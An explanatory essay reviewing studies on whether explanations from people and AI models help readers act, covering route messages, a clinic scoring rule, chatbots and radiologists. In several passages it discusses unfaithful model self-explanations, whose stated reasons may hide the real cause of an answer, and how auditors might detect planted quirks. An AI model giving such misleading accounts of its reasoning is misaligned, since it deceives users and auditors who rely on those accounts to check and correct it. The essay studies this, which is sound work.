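The cook and the person checking for hidden aims want different explanations of the same chocolate soup because they will use them for different purposes. One could therefore judge an explanation by giving it to someone with a task and seeing whether they do the task better. This test doesn't require access to the model's activations or depend on how convincing readers find the text.

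Zhou, Besch and colleagues, in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, tried this with explanations that people wrote for one another. Fifty people each saw 24 maps of a dungeon and wrote messages to guide a partner to hidden treasure, which produced 1,200 messages. The partner would see only the area nearby. One message just told the partner to head for the top right as best they could. A better one went from landmark to landmark, starting with a wooden box and then a wall. The researchers scored the messages with a simulated traveller:

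1. A language model translates the message into guidance for the traveller, such as which moves to make and which areas to aim for.
2. The traveller follows the guidance, seeing only its surroundings. If the guidance fails, it requests a new translation.
3. The researchers calculate *U* = γ*S* − α*R* − β*L*, where *S* is the share of attempts that reach the treasure, *R* is the average number of translations, *L* is the length of the shortest successful route, and the Greek letters are weights.

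They then picked a good, a medium and a bad message for each map and tested them on people. Fifty raters scored how helpful the messages were, and scores rose by about 18 points out of 100 with each higher grade. Another 50 people searched for the treasure without a message, and 150 searched with one. Messages shortened the route by about 8 steps on average, and each higher grade shortened it by nearly 4 more.

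The writers also seem to have followed Grice's maxim of Quantity. They wrote more for maps with many corridors and dead ends, where a mistake has serious consequences, but not for maps where the treasure was further away.

Fifteen messages that people rated highly often failed to guide the simulated traveller. They were long, and 60 per cent of them counted out steps, which looks conscientious but leaves the reader lost after one miscount. For these messages, Zhou and colleagues compared the traveller's failures with people's ratings, not with the routes people took, so the messages may have worked better for people.

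A route explanation describes the dungeon, and nobody asked the writers how they had found the route. It is more like telling the heart patient which test to ask for next than telling him why the model's answer was yes. The experiments are good evidence that it is sensible to judge instructions by their results, but it is less clear whether reasons should be judged the same way.

### A rule that staff can check

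Pafla and colleagues argue that results also matter when judging reasons. In their view, a system is explainable if it gives people stable, public ways to predict what it will do, check it and correct it. They call this embodied explainability because they think people understand things by using them, as a carpenter understands a hammer.

In the main example, an urgent-care clinic uses points to decide which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

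| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Abnormal heart trace | +1 |
| Raised troponin | +1 |
| Aged over 65 | +0.5 |
| Clear cause outside the heart | −1 |

Patients with at least 2 points get the appointment. A nurse enters the details of a patient over 65 with an abnormal trace, whose troponin result hasn't arrived, and the score is 1.5. When the result comes back raised, she changes only that entry and the score becomes 2.5. A physician asks why the patient now qualifies, and she cites the trace and the troponin, an answer anyone in the clinic can check.

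The clinic later adds a chatbot, which recommends the appointment and cites the patient's age and heart trace. The physician asks what it would recommend if only the troponin changed from raised to normal. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture, but that it would probably still recommend the appointment. That answer may be medically reasonable, but it gives the staff no rule to hold the chatbot to.

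People can also use the points to answer the heart patient's question about age, in a way that Pafla and colleagues don't mention. Without age, the total can only be −1, 0, 1 or 2. Age adds half a point, which cannot raise a total of 1 or less to 2, so age cannot change any decision under this rule. Staff who saw age on the list would probably assume it mattered. When a rule is public, people can find out that a listed factor makes no difference if they work through the arithmetic.

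The chatbot conversation is invented, so it illustrates a worry but doesn't measure how often real chatbots behave this way. Staff could also test a real chatbot by changing only the troponin result and running it again several times. Four yes-or-no findings allow only 16 combinations, so the clinic could try them all. Pafla and colleagues accept that larger models might become explainable if designers gave users something definite to edit. They object to open-ended chat because it usually doesn't give users that. They add that putting a chatbot in front of a clear rule could obscure the rule, because staff would then have to interpret prose instead of applying the rule.

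### Order in a waiting room

In another of their examples, a patient named Kai takes ticket 18 at a clinic. The screen calls 7 and 9, then 31, 27 and 44, and people start arguing. An AI assistant displays "Triage override applied" and lists reasons such as stronger symptoms and higher risk, but people keep arguing. Then Mae, the senior clerk, announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that ticket order will then resume. She points to a banner that shows when an override is in progress and which number comes next. After the screen calls number 10, people sit down again.

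Pafla and colleagues use Grice's idea that speakers make their intentions evident to explain Mae's success. Numbers out of order could mean emergencies, a fault or favouritism, and people in the room can't tell which from a list of medical factors. Mae makes clear what the clinic is doing and that she wants everyone to know it. The banner can do this without having intentions of its own because it displays the clinic's intentions.

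One objection is that the assistant only lacked information, and could have made the same announcement if it had known about the accident. Pafla and colleagues reply that more context helps only if it makes the system better able to take part in what people are doing. That seems to give information too little credit, because much of what Mae added was information. But she also promised that number 10 would follow two emergencies, which was definite enough for people in the room to check.

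### When a useful explanation is false

Suppose there had been no accident and Mae was letting in two friends. Her announcement would have calmed the room just as well, and the banner would still have been right about the next number, so people could have used it to decide whether to sit down. A system can therefore be usable in this sense while its stated reasons are false. Public checks limit the deception somewhat, since a third "emergency" would have broken her promise, but they test what happens next, not why the earlier numbers were skipped. The clinic's points are safer because the rule determines the decision, so the stated reason can't misrepresent a hidden one.

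Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge language models' self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to assess rather than as accounts of how the model reached its answer. For instance, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. But they also maintain that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon".

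These claims conflict if both apply to every explanation. A doctor who checks an argument against the patient's record can safely order a scan based on it, even if the argument didn't influence the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues also say the existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations, so on a strict reading nobody could yet know which explanations are safe to act on.

The claims are consistent if the condition applies only to actions that rely on a fact about the model. An engineer who retrains a model because it cited age needs age to have caused the model's output, but the doctor can order a scan whether or not the cited evidence caused the model's answer. Faithfulness still matters somewhat to the doctor, because a hidden influence, such as a famous cardiologist's opinion, can determine which evidence the model lists, and a hurried doctor may not look for what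 is missing.

Sarkar would also have chatbots offer arguments for and against their answers, to get users thinking. When a user asks for an explanation, the chatbot would first display a notice that it can't explain its own behaviour. To support this approach, Sarkar cites findings that guiding questions improve reading comprehension, and that people judge logic better when a system frames its explanations as questions.

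The notice overstates the case, since training can enable models to report fairly accurately how a hint affected their answers. A more accurate notice would warn that the reasons given may not be the ones that determined the answer. But Sarkar is right that people often care most about whether the output is correct and what to do if it isn't. Sources they can look up may help more with that than any self-explanation.

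### Whether explanations improve decisions

Palod and colleagues tested explanations for and against an answer, which are close to what Sarkar proposes. Participants who saw them judged 60.4 per cent of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 53.8 per cent for those who saw only the answers. But people who read the model's own reasoning text also scored 60.4 per cent, accepting more of the right answers and more of the wrong ones.

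Whether explanations made people too trusting in this experiment depends on the measure. When people saw no explanation, 47.3 per cent of the answers they accepted were wrong. The figure was 43.9 per cent with one-sided explanations and 40.9 per cent with arguments on both sides, so by this measure every kind of explanation helped. With only 25 people in each group, such small differences are weak evidence either way.

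*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with less encouraging results. In it, 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the facts of each case and GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, and the extremely persuasive ones mainly slowed people down. But people followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and a later exploratory analysis found that much of this extra reliance came when the model was wrong.

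This fits the wider research on AI decision aids, which covers many systems other than language models. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of earlier studies and found that people with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no support. But explanations added little to the advice alone, and studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

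Experts might benefit more, since they can check what they read. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

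| What the radiologists saw | Gain over no AI (percentage points) | GPT-4's own accuracy (per cent) | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 5.0 | 75 | 30.6 |
| Five possible diagnoses | 2.5 | 65 (first on the list) | 80.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 80 | 30.4 |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. Spitzer and colleagues think it helped the radiologists spot the model's mistakes. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list, since radiologists who saw just the diagnosis resisted wrong advice equally well. The group with step-by-step reasoning also got slightly better advice. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but it had no significant effect in cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format. GPT-4 alone was more accurate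 than any group. The experiment is good evidence that the form of an explanation matters to doctors, but weaker evidence that explanations help them catch errors.

### Training explanations to be useful

If ordinary explanations don't improve decisions much, developers could train models to produce ones that do. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for telling human writing from AI writing. They first collected 21,263 judgements from 2,452 volunteers, who read short posts with hints from leading models about what to look for. The volunteers were right 51.3 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

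From these judgements, the researchers trained a predictor of how a reader would respond to a given post and hint. They then trained another model to write hints, with this reward:

*r* = max(1 + log *q*, −5)

Here *q* is the predicted probability that a reader of the hint will answer correctly. A hint with *q* = 0.9 earns about 0.9, one with *q* = 0.5 earns about 0.3, and one with *q* = 0.1 loses 1.3, so the training punishes badly misleading hints heavily. (The researchers also penalised long hints and large departures from the original model.)

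In a new experiment with 693 people, readers of these hints were right an estimated 63.7 per cent of the time. The best rival method, which used a model's guesses in place of human judgements, reached 55.1 per cent. Hints trained to match an AI judge's preferences reached only 51.0 per cent, which is more evidence that an explanation can be preferred without being useful. Every group had hints, so the experiment doesn't show how much the best ones helped, or whether the others made people less accurate.

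This training doesn't reward hints for reporting how the model would classify the post. The hints weren't supposed to give a verdict, but they can suggest one. Shu and colleagues describe an AI-written post whose narrator is "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. Two hints can quote that phrase and suggest different verdicts. A hint to look for neatly balanced emotions suggests that a machine wrote the post, while a hint to look for informal, emotional words suggests that a person did. Readers may therefore have improved partly by picking up the model's verdict from the hints' wording, without learning to recognise AI writing. That would still help them classify a post that comes with a hint, but it would help less with posts they have to judge alone.

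### What a patient, a doctor and an auditor need

The heart patient usually can't judge the medical reasoning or rerun the model. An explanation is useful to him if it leads to a sensible next step, such as having his heart trace rechecked. Researchers could test this much as Zhou and colleagues tested routes, by comparing what patients do with and without the explanation. But if he wants to challenge the answer, the explanation also has to be faithful. Otherwise, he may spend months disputing the relevance of his age when the model's answer depended on something else.

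A doctor using a model's answer to treat a patient needs evidence she can check. Whether that evidence determined the model's output matters little for the treatment. The fairest test compares doctors who see the explanation with doctors who see only the model's answer. It reports results separately for cases where the model is wrong, because an overall average can hide the fact that an explanation format helps doctors with easy cases but misleads them on hard ones.

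Auditors look for faults in a model, including causes of its answers that its explanations leave out. Pafla and colleagues think many techniques that don't work as explanations for ordinary users are still valuable for auditing, because experts can connect them to things they can inspect and change. Herrewijnen and colleagues would also let auditors use self-explanations, but consider them insufficient for systems that make high-stakes decisions without supervision. For an auditor, a sound medical argument can be worse than no explanation if the model answered "yes" because of a quirk in the question's wording. A suitable test would be to plant such a quirk and see whether auditors find it sooner with the explanations than without.
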